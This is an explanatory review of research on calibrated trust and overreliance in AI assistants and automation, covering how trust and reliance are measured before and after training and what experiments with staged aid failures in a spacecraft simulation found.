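# Calibrated trust and overtrust in AI assistants, and what hands-on training does to them

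## What calibrated trust and overtrust mean

Trust in an AI assistant is calibrated when it matches how often the assistant is right on the task at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that accuracy justifies, and undertrust is less. An AI assistant here means any system that gives answers or advice a person may accept or reject, which today is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model. The vocabulary comes from earlier research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, where crews sometimes left a failing machine in charge and operators sometimes refused to use machines that worked. Most of it also applies to AI assistants, though some of it fits awkwardly.

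Suppose a personnel officer in a mid-sized company has to tell a colleague whether he will keep a state allowance if he goes from working five days a week to three. She asks an AI assistant, which replies within seconds, in two clear paragraphs, that he will keep it as long as his monthly earnings stay under a limit, which it gives to the cent. The answer would read just as well if the limit were last year's or the rule belonged to a different allowance. Because she has no legal training, she is a non-specialist here, a user who lacks the expertise to judge the answer by reading it.

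*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes an assistant built for questions very like hers. It covers SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and draws on Indiana's policy manual. The researchers instructed the model to introduce itself as a policy expert and to add, wherever an answer could affect someone's eligibility, that the information "may not be entirely accurate". An applicant who reads both statements still has to work out how much to trust the answer.

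### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person expects the assistant to be right or to help, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answers. Lee and See (2004) draw this distinction in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, people's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, that trust affects whether they intend to use it, and they act on the intention if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, effort, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability also influence this process.

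So reliance can change while trust stays the same. The personnel officer looks up the earnings limit before she replies on Tuesday, but on Friday at five, with three people waiting, she forwards the assistant's answer without checking it, although she expects it to be right as often as she did on Tuesday. Trust can also change while reliance stays the same. If she hears that the assistant gave someone else an outdated figure, she may expect it to be right less often but still forward its answers unchecked, because the handbook runs to 400 pages and the agency's phone line has an hour's queue.

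People can rely too heavily on an aid that they rate as less reliable than it is. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target in a simplified flight simulation while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid was 94% reliable, but the students' average estimate was between 81% and 82%, so by the definition above they undertrusted it. Yet they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the students who had no aid, and they followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong recommendations that their own instruments contradicted. They gave their estimates after the session, so they may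 have trusted the aid more when they made the errors. Still, a trainer who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that these students needed more confidence in the aid.

Self-confidence matters particularly for non-specialists. Lee and See cite a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors lowered drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, the personnel officer, who is unfamiliar with benefits law, may keep relying on an assistant after errors that would make a benefits lawyer stop.

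*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and notes that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. *Human Trust in AI*, by the economist Bernd Irlenbusch (2026), uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty. It reviews experiments that typically infer trust from behaviour, such as disclosing data, taking advice or delegating a decision. In medical education, *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) also defines overtrust as a behaviour, namely accepting AI advice without adequate scrutiny. A claim that a course "reduced overtrust" may therefore mean that people gave lower trust ratings or that they checked more answers, so it is worth finding out which was measured.

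### Matching trust to ability

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph of a person's trust against the machine's capability. The two match on the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and later authors mostly call undertrust. Nobody can judge whether trust is calibrated without knowing how good the system is, which is often missed in discussions of training. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that raised or lowered trust without comparing it with the system's ability. Irlenbusch makes the same point about behaviour, since use or acceptance alone doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. A workshop that leaves people more suspicious of an assistant may have calibrated their trust, or it may have pushed them into undertrust.

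Trust that matches an assistant's average accuracy can still be of little use. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of questions about who qualifies for an allowance and 50% of questions about exceptions for people with two jobs, and the personnel officer asks both kinds equally often. If she expects it to be right 70% of the time on either kind, her trust matches its overall accuracy, but she overtrusts it by 20 percentage points on the exceptions and undertrusts it by 20 on the questions about who qualifies. Her trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's word for how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in what the system can do produce only small differences in trust.

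Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the assistant and particular times. With high functional specificity, the officer trusts the assistant to different degrees for different tasks, such as shortening a letter and stating a current earnings limit. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows changes in the assistant's ability over time. For example, it drops in the week after the government revises the limits and recovers once she has seen the assistant give the new figures. People who form a single, fixed judgment of the whole assistant have neither kind of specificity.

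Discrimination is narrower than the ideas above, which concern kinds of tasks and stretches of time. It is the ability to tell the assistant's correct answers from its wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject them. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the stated confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Overall, the confidence information did not make their use of the advice more accurate. They had become more likely to reject advice on those trials without becoming better at judging it, and much training risks the same result.

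### Misuse, disuse and the errors that follow

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two ways reliance goes wrong their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they found that false alarms are a common cause. Neither term implies bad intent, although "misuse" in AI policy usually means using AI to do harm. As an example of misplaced reliance, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

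For a single answer, overreliance means accepting wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance. If the company closes its benefits desk when it buys the assistant, the personnel officer has nobody left to ask, and training her won't fix that.

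Complacency is checking an automated system less than the task requires. The officer used to open the handbook for every answer; after two quiet months she opens it for one in ten, and on busy days for none. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Lee and See describe older laboratory work in which people whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, while people with several jobs at once missed many. Experienced pilots did no better.

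Applying this definition requires a judgement about what "the task requires". Lee and See report an objection from the psychologist Neville Moray that checking only occasionally can be the best policy when checks take a lot of time or effort and failures are rare. Skitka's results with students give this some support. Students with the aid made errors, but they still responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The officer is not complacent for skipping a check when a mistake would waste only a minute, but may be when a mistake would affect a colleague's allowance.

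Automation bias means letting automated advice replace one's own effort to find and weigh evidence. It can happen in two ways, and Skitka designed a set of scenario studies to separate them. For example, an officer may never open the handbook because the assistant has already given her an answer. Or she may open it, see a limit that differs from the assistant's, and decide that the assistant probably knows better. A reminder to look things up could help in the first case but would not help in the second, because she has already looked.

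Two types of error result. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the assistant's list of documents for the claim leaves out a form with a deadline, and the officer works from the list and misses the deadline. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the assistant wrongly says that the colleague no longer qualifies and the officer tells him not to apply. Somebody could have checked that statement on the screen, but an omission leaves no statement to check, so to avoid it the officer has to know, or find out, what a complete list would contain.

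### Why assistants strain the older terms

An alarm has one job, so engineers can count how often it sounds when it should and when it should not, and an operator can learn the figures. Calibrated trust in an assistant needs a similar number, but it is hard to say which one. It could be the assistant's record on benefits questions in general, or only on questions about part-time workers in this country since the law last changed. People bring assistants almost any task, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the output may be partly correct, or may concern a matter on which no agreed standard exists. For example, an answer that gives the right rule but the wrong limit cannot be counted as simply right or wrong.

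AI assistants are also better at some tasks than others, and users can't easily see where their abilities end. In the factory simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. People can evidently adjust their trust in each part of a machine separately (functional specificity) when the parts are distinct. A chatbot, however, has one text box for everything, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such generality can foster an illusion of universal competence, so that good help with a letter raises expectations about tax law.

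A language model's prose can also affect trust. Older aids often gave wrong output in a form, such as a warning light, that gave no impression of quality. Language models can state fabricated material in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users come to take polish for reliability. They cite lawyers, working in their own field, who filed a court brief with six language-model-generated citations to cases that did not exist. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study that applies Lee and See's model to chatbots, lists knowledge of the subject among the factors that influence calibration, and the personnel officer has little of it.

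Users often get no sign that the assistant has made an error. Skitka's students could have caught every wrong recommendation by glancing at a gauge, but the officer's mistake may surface months later as a demand for repayment. The demand goes to her colleague, and neither of them connects it with the assistant. This removes what Lee and See call the performance basis of trust, which is what users have seen the system do. Lee and See name two other bases, process (how the system works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A user who cannot observe performance must rely on those or on the style of the answers.

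Finally, vendors often replace the model behind an assistant, sometimes under the same product name. Lee and See found that trust falls and recovers after a temporary fault, but that with a permanent fault it declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A new version fits neither pattern because it removes some old faults and may add new ones, so the officer's knowledge of where to be careful goes out of date without notice.

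### Three things called training

"Training" covers activities that have little in common, and an evaluator who treats them as one will not know which worked. One is instruction about the system, such as a talk on how language models produce text, a published error rate, or a warning under the chat window. From this kind of training, the officer learns that the assistant sometimes gives outdated limits.

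A planned failure is an error that the trainer puts into an exercise so that trainees encounter it and find out about it. For example, a trainee might work on ten enquiries, three of which the trainer has arranged to come back with wrong answers. It is essential that she finds out about these errors, because if she doesn't notice them and nobody tells her afterwards, the assistant will seem to her to have made no mistakes.

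In plain use, a person works with the assistant and learns only from the answers they happen to get and the errors they happen to discover. According to Lee and See, people mostly have to rely on automation for their trust in it to grow, and they may watch it less as they trust it more, so trust can reinforce itself and keep growing despite occasional faults. An afternoon workshop in which staff try out a chatbot on their own tasks is hands-on training, but it is still plain use unless somebody has staged errors and revealed them.

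Whether experiencing an aid's failures affects people differently from being told about them is an old experimental question. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing a fault, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The experience reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Shaikh and Eppich now propose the same kind of exercise for clinicians, who would encounter AI errors in simulation and practise overriding them, but no trial has tested it yet.

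The experimenters in Skitka's study explained the task to the students, warned them that the aid could be wrong and gave them two five-minute practice runs. The students still followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations. Every student with the aid had heard the warning, so the results cannot show whether it helped a little or did nothing.

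## Measuring trust and reliance before and after training

To show that a course worked, a trainer has to measure the same people before and after it, and the result can depend on which measure she chooses. Most trainers will think of a questionnaire first, because it takes five minutes and needs no preparation. Asking people to estimate the assistant's accuracy is useful only if the real accuracy is known. The trainer has to prepare questions whose answers she knows to find out which answers people accept, and she needs a record of what they checked. The extra work is worthwhile because the easier measures can miss the difference between people who have become more cautious and people who have become better at spotting errors.

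### Trust questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) introduced one of the most widely used trust questionnaires. Respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five are negative, such as that the system is deceptive, and seven are positive, such as that it is dependable. Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the negative statements and average all twelve, which treats distrust as simply a lack of trust.

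Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, prefer to treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, because a person can make good use of an assistant and still be wary of some of its answers. A personnel officer who uses the assistant daily but looks up every figure it gives her might score high on both. Combining the two into a single score would put her in the middle of the scale, beside a colleague who has barely tried it. Their own data are inconclusive. They had 131 people rate their trust and distrust with one question each, and people who rated one high mostly rated the other low, possibly because they reversed their answer.

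Newer scales refer to AI rather than automation in general. The eight-statement scale for explainable AI by Robert Hoffman and colleagues (2018) includes a statement that the respondent likes using the system for making decisions, so part of the score reflects liking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a scale of trust and "belief intention" and treated the result as subjective reliance, which is closer to a plan to act than to an attitude. Scores from these scales are not comparable, so a trainer should use the same scale before and after training. The wording should also name the task ("the assistant's answers about benefits"), since people may trust the same chatbot differently for writing letters and for answering legal questions.

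A questionnaire of this sort cannot show overtrust by itself, because a score of, say, 4.8 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any level of accuracy.

### Estimates of the assistant's accuracy

Trust expressed as a percentage can be compared with the assistant's actual accuracy. The trainer asks, "Of 100 questions like these, how many will the assistant answer correctly?" and subtracts the actual number from the estimate. If an officer expects 95 correct answers and the assistant gets 80, she overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. To find the actual number, someone has to put the same kinds of questions to the same version of the assistant and mark the replies against an answer key.

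Group averages can mislead. If the correct figure is 80, and half the staff say 60 and half say 100, the mean is right although everyone is 20 points out. The trainer should therefore work out each person's gap and average the gaps, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. Asking about each kind of question separately also helps, so that overtrust on exceptions cannot cancel out undertrust on ordinary questions.

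People need more than an accurate estimate of how often an AI is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish this belief from the choice a person makes in a particular case, after seeing the question and the advice. They suggest that telling people the AI's accuracy could correct a wrong belief. If people hold the right belief and still choose badly, they may lack the motivation to process the information in front of them, which calls for a different remedy. A week after a course teaches people that an AI is right 80% of the time, everyone might still give the right estimate but accept the same wrong answers as before.

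### Accepting correct and wrong answers

To see the choices themselves, the trainer needs a test in which people answer questions with the assistant's answers in front of them and she knows which of those answers are wrong. She then measures the share of correct answers that people accept and, separately, the share of wrong ones. Peters and Scharlau did this with students and online participants, who sorted images into two categories with advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI. They report that people accepted 85.5% of the correct advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. The overall acceptance rate, 77%, does not show this difference.

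Some studies combine the two shares into one score, the percentage of answers that people handled properly by accepting the correct ones and rejecting the wrong ones. That score can rise merely because people accept more. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts every answer unread scores 80%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers warn against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong.

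The test should also contain errors that a trained person could catch. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If the assistant tends to give last year's limits, for example, the officer can learn to check the year. If every error is random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. A test full of random errors would therefore make any course in spotting errors look useless.

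### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

People often accept an answer that they would have given anyway, and counting this as reliance exaggerates the assistant's influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a two-stage design, which they take from research on human advisers. A person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the questions on which the first answer and the advice agree, because an unchanged answer doesn't reveal whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

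Relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers that the person changed to the correct advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance = initially right answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose well would score 1 on each. Suppose the officer answers 50 questions, and the assistant is right on 40 of them. On those 40, her first answer is wrong 16 times, and she switches to the assistant's answer in 12 of those cases, so her relative AI reliance is 12/16, or 0.75. On the 10 questions where the assistant is wrong, her first answer is right 6 times, and she keeps it twice, so her relative self-reliance is 2/6, or 0.33. She is good at taking correct advice but poor at resisting wrong advice. Her acceptance rate for correct answers is 36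 out of 40, but on 24 of those 36 she had already given the same answer.

Interpreting a change requires both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the fall in relative self-reliance could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%), but the pattern suggests that examples made people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was right.

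Two-stage studies can also define "overreliance" differently. Suppose that on the remaining four questions with wrong advice, the officer had made the same mistake as the assistant and kept her answer. She would then have accepted eight of ten wrong answers, or 80%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, gives a formula that counts only the right answers people abandoned for wrong advice and divides them by all the questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed. By that formula, her overreliance is 4/22, or 18%. Anyone comparing a course's results with published ones should check that both use the same denominator.

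The two-stage design suits people who know something about the subject. The officer doesn't know this year's earnings limit, so her first answer will be a guess and nearly always wrong, leaving hardly any questions for measuring relative self-reliance. Having to commit to an answer may also make people think harder than they would at work, so a two-stage test could make their reliance look better than it is. Peters and Scharlau collected the first answers in a separate laboratory session at least a day earlier. This avoids prompting people to think harder, but their answers may change between sessions for reasons unrelated to the advice. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, people followed it 74% of the time if it was correct and 35% if it was wrong. Since there were only two categories, these figures correspond to a relative AI reliance of 0.74 and a relative self-reliance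 of 0.65.

### Telling better judgement from more caution

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. Applied to advice, "accept" is the response and correct advice is the signal. H, the hit rate, is the share of correct answers that people accept. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Two formulas combine them:

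d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64. The theory assumes that each answer looks more or less right to a person, that correct answers look right more often, and that she accepts any answer that looks right enough. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between her average impressions of correct and wrong answers, and is 0 if she cannot tell them apart. The other measure, c, describes how right an answer must look before she accepts it. It is below 0 if she leans towards accepting and above 0 if she leans towards rejecting.

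Suppose a test contains 100 of the assistant's answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong. When people reject an answer they substitute their own, which is right half the time. Two courses then produce these results:

| | Before training | After Course A | After Course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| H | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
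| F | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| c | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 80 | 75 | 83 |

Both courses cut overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 80% to 50%, so they would look equal in an evaluation that reported only this figure. But Course A made people reject more answers of both kinds. They rejected 20 correct answers, up from four, d′ fell slightly, and they ended up with five fewer right answers. After Course B, people rejected as many wrong answers as after Course A but no more correct ones than before training, so only Course B taught them to discriminate between the two. The criterion, c, moved towards neutral after both courses, so a change in c alone does not show that people have merely become more cautious.

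Before training, these people's threshold for suspicion was about as good as their judgement allowed. With d′ at 0.80, no other threshold would give more than about 80.3 right answers on average, so a warning that only makes people more or less suspicious could hardly improve their results on this test.

That changes if people who reject an answer look it up in a handbook that is always right. They would get 84 answers right before training and 90 after either course, but they would need 30 look-ups after Course A and only 14 after Course B. A manager might accept the extra work where a wrong answer could cost a colleague his allowance.

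A higher d′ does not necessarily mean that people have learned anything about the assistant. Someone who ignores the advice but gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right on her own will agree with 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.05. If a course teaches benefits law as well as how to use the assistant, d′ may rise only because people know the law better. Recording people's answers before they see the advice lets the trainer measure how much their own knowledge has improved.

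Readers should also check what a study treats as the signal. In Peters and Scharlau's analysis, the signal is the image's category, so their d′ measures how well people sorted images. It rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. Applying the formulas above to their acceptance rates gives a d′ of about 1.18 for telling correct advice from wrong, though this pools the answers of people with very different abilities.

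If somebody accepts none of the wrong answers or all of the correct ones, d′ is infinite, because z is infinite at 0 and at 1. The usual remedy, which Peters and Scharlau also apply, is to add 0.5 to every count. Zero acceptances out of 20 then become 0.5 out of 21, and F becomes 0.024. In a test with only 20 wrong answers, each one accepted raises F by five percentage points, so one person's d′ is a rough figure.

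Guo and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of lost points. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who knows, in each case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right. They then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to accept the AI's advice exactly as often as the person does. The points she loses under that restriction are reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely. Any further shortfall in the person's score is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

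For example, suppose the officer and the assistant disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each. The assistant is right on 90% of the 60 questions about who qualifies and on 40% of the 40 questions about exceptions. The ideal policy is for the officer to follow the assistant on who qualifies and her own judgment on exceptions, which gives 78 right answers. If she follows the assistant on everything, she gets 70, and the eight missing answers are reliance loss. If she follows it on 60 questions chosen without regard to their kind, she relies on it as often as she should but can expect only 54 right answers, and all 24 missing answers are discrimination loss.

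This helps explain a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet in some of those experiments, most of the lost performance comes from people accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. People who are poor at telling right advice from wrong can make both errors, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition treats every acceptance of wrong advice alike. Accepting wrong advice matters less when the person was about as likely as the AI to be wrong than when she was much more likely to be right.

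### Recording what people check

All the scores so far count an answer that someone verified the same as one they accepted unread, but researchers can use logs to tell the two apart. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording which sources people open and what follow-up questions they ask. They argue that little checking combined with heavy reliance may indicate overreliance even when the usual scores look fine. Simulator studies of process control have long scored operators on how many of the necessary checks they make.

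Logs are also available in ordinary work, where nobody has marked the assistant's answers as right or wrong. But a click shows only that the officer opened the handbook, and she may have read the wrong line. More checking is not always better. If a course has taught people where the assistant tends to fail, they should check earnings limits more often, and the wording of letters no more often than before.

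Reliance on chatbots is harder to record because people can accept part of an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures are designed for a single decision, whereas in a conversation people refine their questions and ask again, and an early suggestion may influence everything after it. They propose tracking reliance at each turn, comparing people's drafts with their final text, and scoring the parts of an answer separately. In a test on benefits, the trainer could score the rule, the limit and the deadline as three claims and calculate H and F from claims rather than whole answers.

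When answers are numbers, researchers can also measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If the officer first guesses that the limit is 500 euros, the assistant says 600 and she settles on 575, the weight is 0.75.

### What researchers measure and what trust scales can add

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies from 2020 to 2025 that measured it through behaviour. Ten looked only at whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence on a decision was beneficial or detrimental. The approaches also use different terms for the same outcome. When a person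 starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, it may be called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. A trainer who measured only overreliance would miss the damage done by Course A. Twenty studies had people answer before they saw the advice, twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the tasks were classifications with fixed answers, and Raees and Papangelis say that measures for generative AI are still badly underexplored. The evidence behind these metrics comes mostly from people sorting reviews, pictures and loan applications, and much less from staff asking a chatbot about their work.

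Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, since a person may highly trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people agree with an AI and follow it. In a typical experiment, researchers make the AI more or less trustworthy and record how much people rely on it. They may then report a finding about trust without having measured anyone's attitude.

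This criticism applies to studies that infer trust from behaviour, so a defender of trust scales can use it to argue for asking people directly. People's answers are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores agreed with the AI's recommendations more often (r = 0.425), and those who used the underlying evidence more tended to have lower scores. Even Peters and Scharlau's single question about trust correlated with acceptance at 0.37, and they expect validated questionnaires to capture more than one question can.

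Trust ratings can also help explain behaviour. If staff trust the assistant less after a course but still forward its answers unchecked, the reason may be that checking means waiting an hour on the agency's phone line, a delay that more training won't shorten.

A correlation of 0.425 still leaves more than four fifths of the variation in agreement unexplained. In Peters and Scharlau's data, people with higher trust gained more from correct advice but also lost more from wrong advice, with correlations of almost equal size. Their ratings therefore reflected how ready they were to accept advice, but gave little sign of whether they could tell good advice from bad. A trainer who took lower trust as a sign of success might well have preferred Course A to Course B. Trust scales are worth adding to a test that includes known errors, but they cannot replace it.

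Benk and Sokol raise another objection, which also applies to the behavioural measures. Calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer and that the options and goals are fixed. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, but say that many real decisions are not well defined, and that Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. For example, there is a correct answer to whether the officer's colleague keeps his allowance if he works three days a week, but whether he should cut his hours depends on his health, his savings and what he wants, and he may still be working out what he wants as he talks to the assistant. A good score on questions about earnings limits is no evidence that he, or the officer, would handle the assistant's advice on that decision well.

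## Practising with a system that is made to fail

Staging a failure during training takes more work than warning people that failures occur, and it is worthwhile only if people who experience a failure then behave differently from people who were only warned. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared the two approaches in a series of experiments with engineering students. They used a simulation that logs nearly everything a person checks, so most of their results concern behaviour rather than trust.

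### The spacecraft simulation

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits, and they run without help until something breaks. For example, a valve may leak, stick open or become blocked, or a sensor may fail. The operator then has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the damaged subsystem by hand. In the later version, the alarm light turns green after a correct repair. If the repair was wrong, the light stays red and the manual work continues, so the operator soon discovers the mistake.

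A diagnostic aid does part of this job. When it detects a fault, it raises an alarm, names a cause and usually recommends what to do. The most automated version also carries out the steps once the operator confirms them. The aid can fail either by missing a fault, so that no alarm sounds, or by naming the wrong cause.

Operators also record a reading every minute and, at unpredictable moments, click an icon to confirm that the radio link works. These small side tasks compete with the aid for the operators' attention, which is when complacency tends to appear.

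Operators can check every diagnosis, but they have to click on a tank, flow meter or history graph to reveal its reading for ten seconds. If the aid names a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow normal, and the meter shows a flow far below normal, the diagnosis is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that most faults take two to four readings to confirm. The hardest also require the operator to intervene in the system and watch what happens. The researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis requires, so they can measure checking as the percentage of those readings the operator opens before ordering the repair.

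The log also records what people look at while the aid is silent. An operator who takes silence to mean that all is well has no reason to open any readings, but one who allows for missed alarms will keep checking them. For the personnel officer, looking up an earnings limit that the assistant has given her is like checking a diagnosis, and searching the handbook for a form it may have left out is like checking the readings when no alarm has sounded.

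### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

In an early experiment with 24 people, some participants met wrong diagnoses while practising with the aid, and the others were only told that it might fail. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, those who had met wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not open more readings while the aid was silent. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is about five people and too few to show whether the training affected such errors.

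Bahner and colleagues then ran a complementary experiment in which the aid missed faults instead of misdiagnosing them. They recruited 24 students and analysed 23, because one had not followed the procedure. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second day, the experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The students then practised with the aid on ten faults. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of the faults, while for the rest it detected and diagnosed all ten correctly. To make sure the first group noticed the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

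The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Before the first nine faults, students who had experienced missed alarms opened an average of 19.06 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14.43 for students who had only heard the warning.

When the aid missed its first fault, eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning (80%) made an omission error, which here meant failing to act before a reading passed its outer limit. Two of the eleven students who had experienced missed alarms (18.2%) did so. The groups were very small, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

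The difference had almost vanished by the second miss, when the error rates were 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned students had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others had learned in practice. The benefit of the planned failures was therefore protection against the first real one. That may matter little in a simulator, where another chance comes within the hour. But the personnel officer may never hear about the first form that the assistant left off a list, in which case she can't learn from it as the students did.

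Training with missed alarms made no difference to how people handled diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

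The two experiments thus produced opposite patterns:

| Failure met in training | Checking of the aid's diagnoses | Checking while the aid was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | More thorough | No increase |
| Missed alarms | No difference | More frequent |

Bahner and colleagues conclude that people who experience a failure become warier of the function that failed, but not of the aid as a whole. They regard this as a strength because it shows the high functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. It also makes training harder, because an exercise on one kind of error may leave people as careless as before about another. Bahner and colleagues therefore advise that training cover every function of a system and the failures associated with it.

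The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Each "no difference" in the table comes from about two dozen people, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the one for wrong diagnoses was found in an exploratory analysis. Neither experiment compared both kinds of training within one group of participants. The equal rates of commission errors are also weak evidence, because all the students had met at least two missed alarms before the wrong diagnosis appeared, either in the test alone or in training and the test. The overall rate is stronger evidence, since about three quarters of the students accepted the aid's wrong explanation of a fault even after it had missed earlier ones. However, Bahner and colleagues cite a process-control study by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another.

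If the pattern holds for AI assistants, an exercise full of outdated earnings limits would teach the personnel officer to look up limits, but she might still not ask whether a list of forms was complete. So a course would need to include incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. But people may not distinguish between the two when both appear in the same text box, so their wariness might spread further than it did in the simulator, even to reliable answers.

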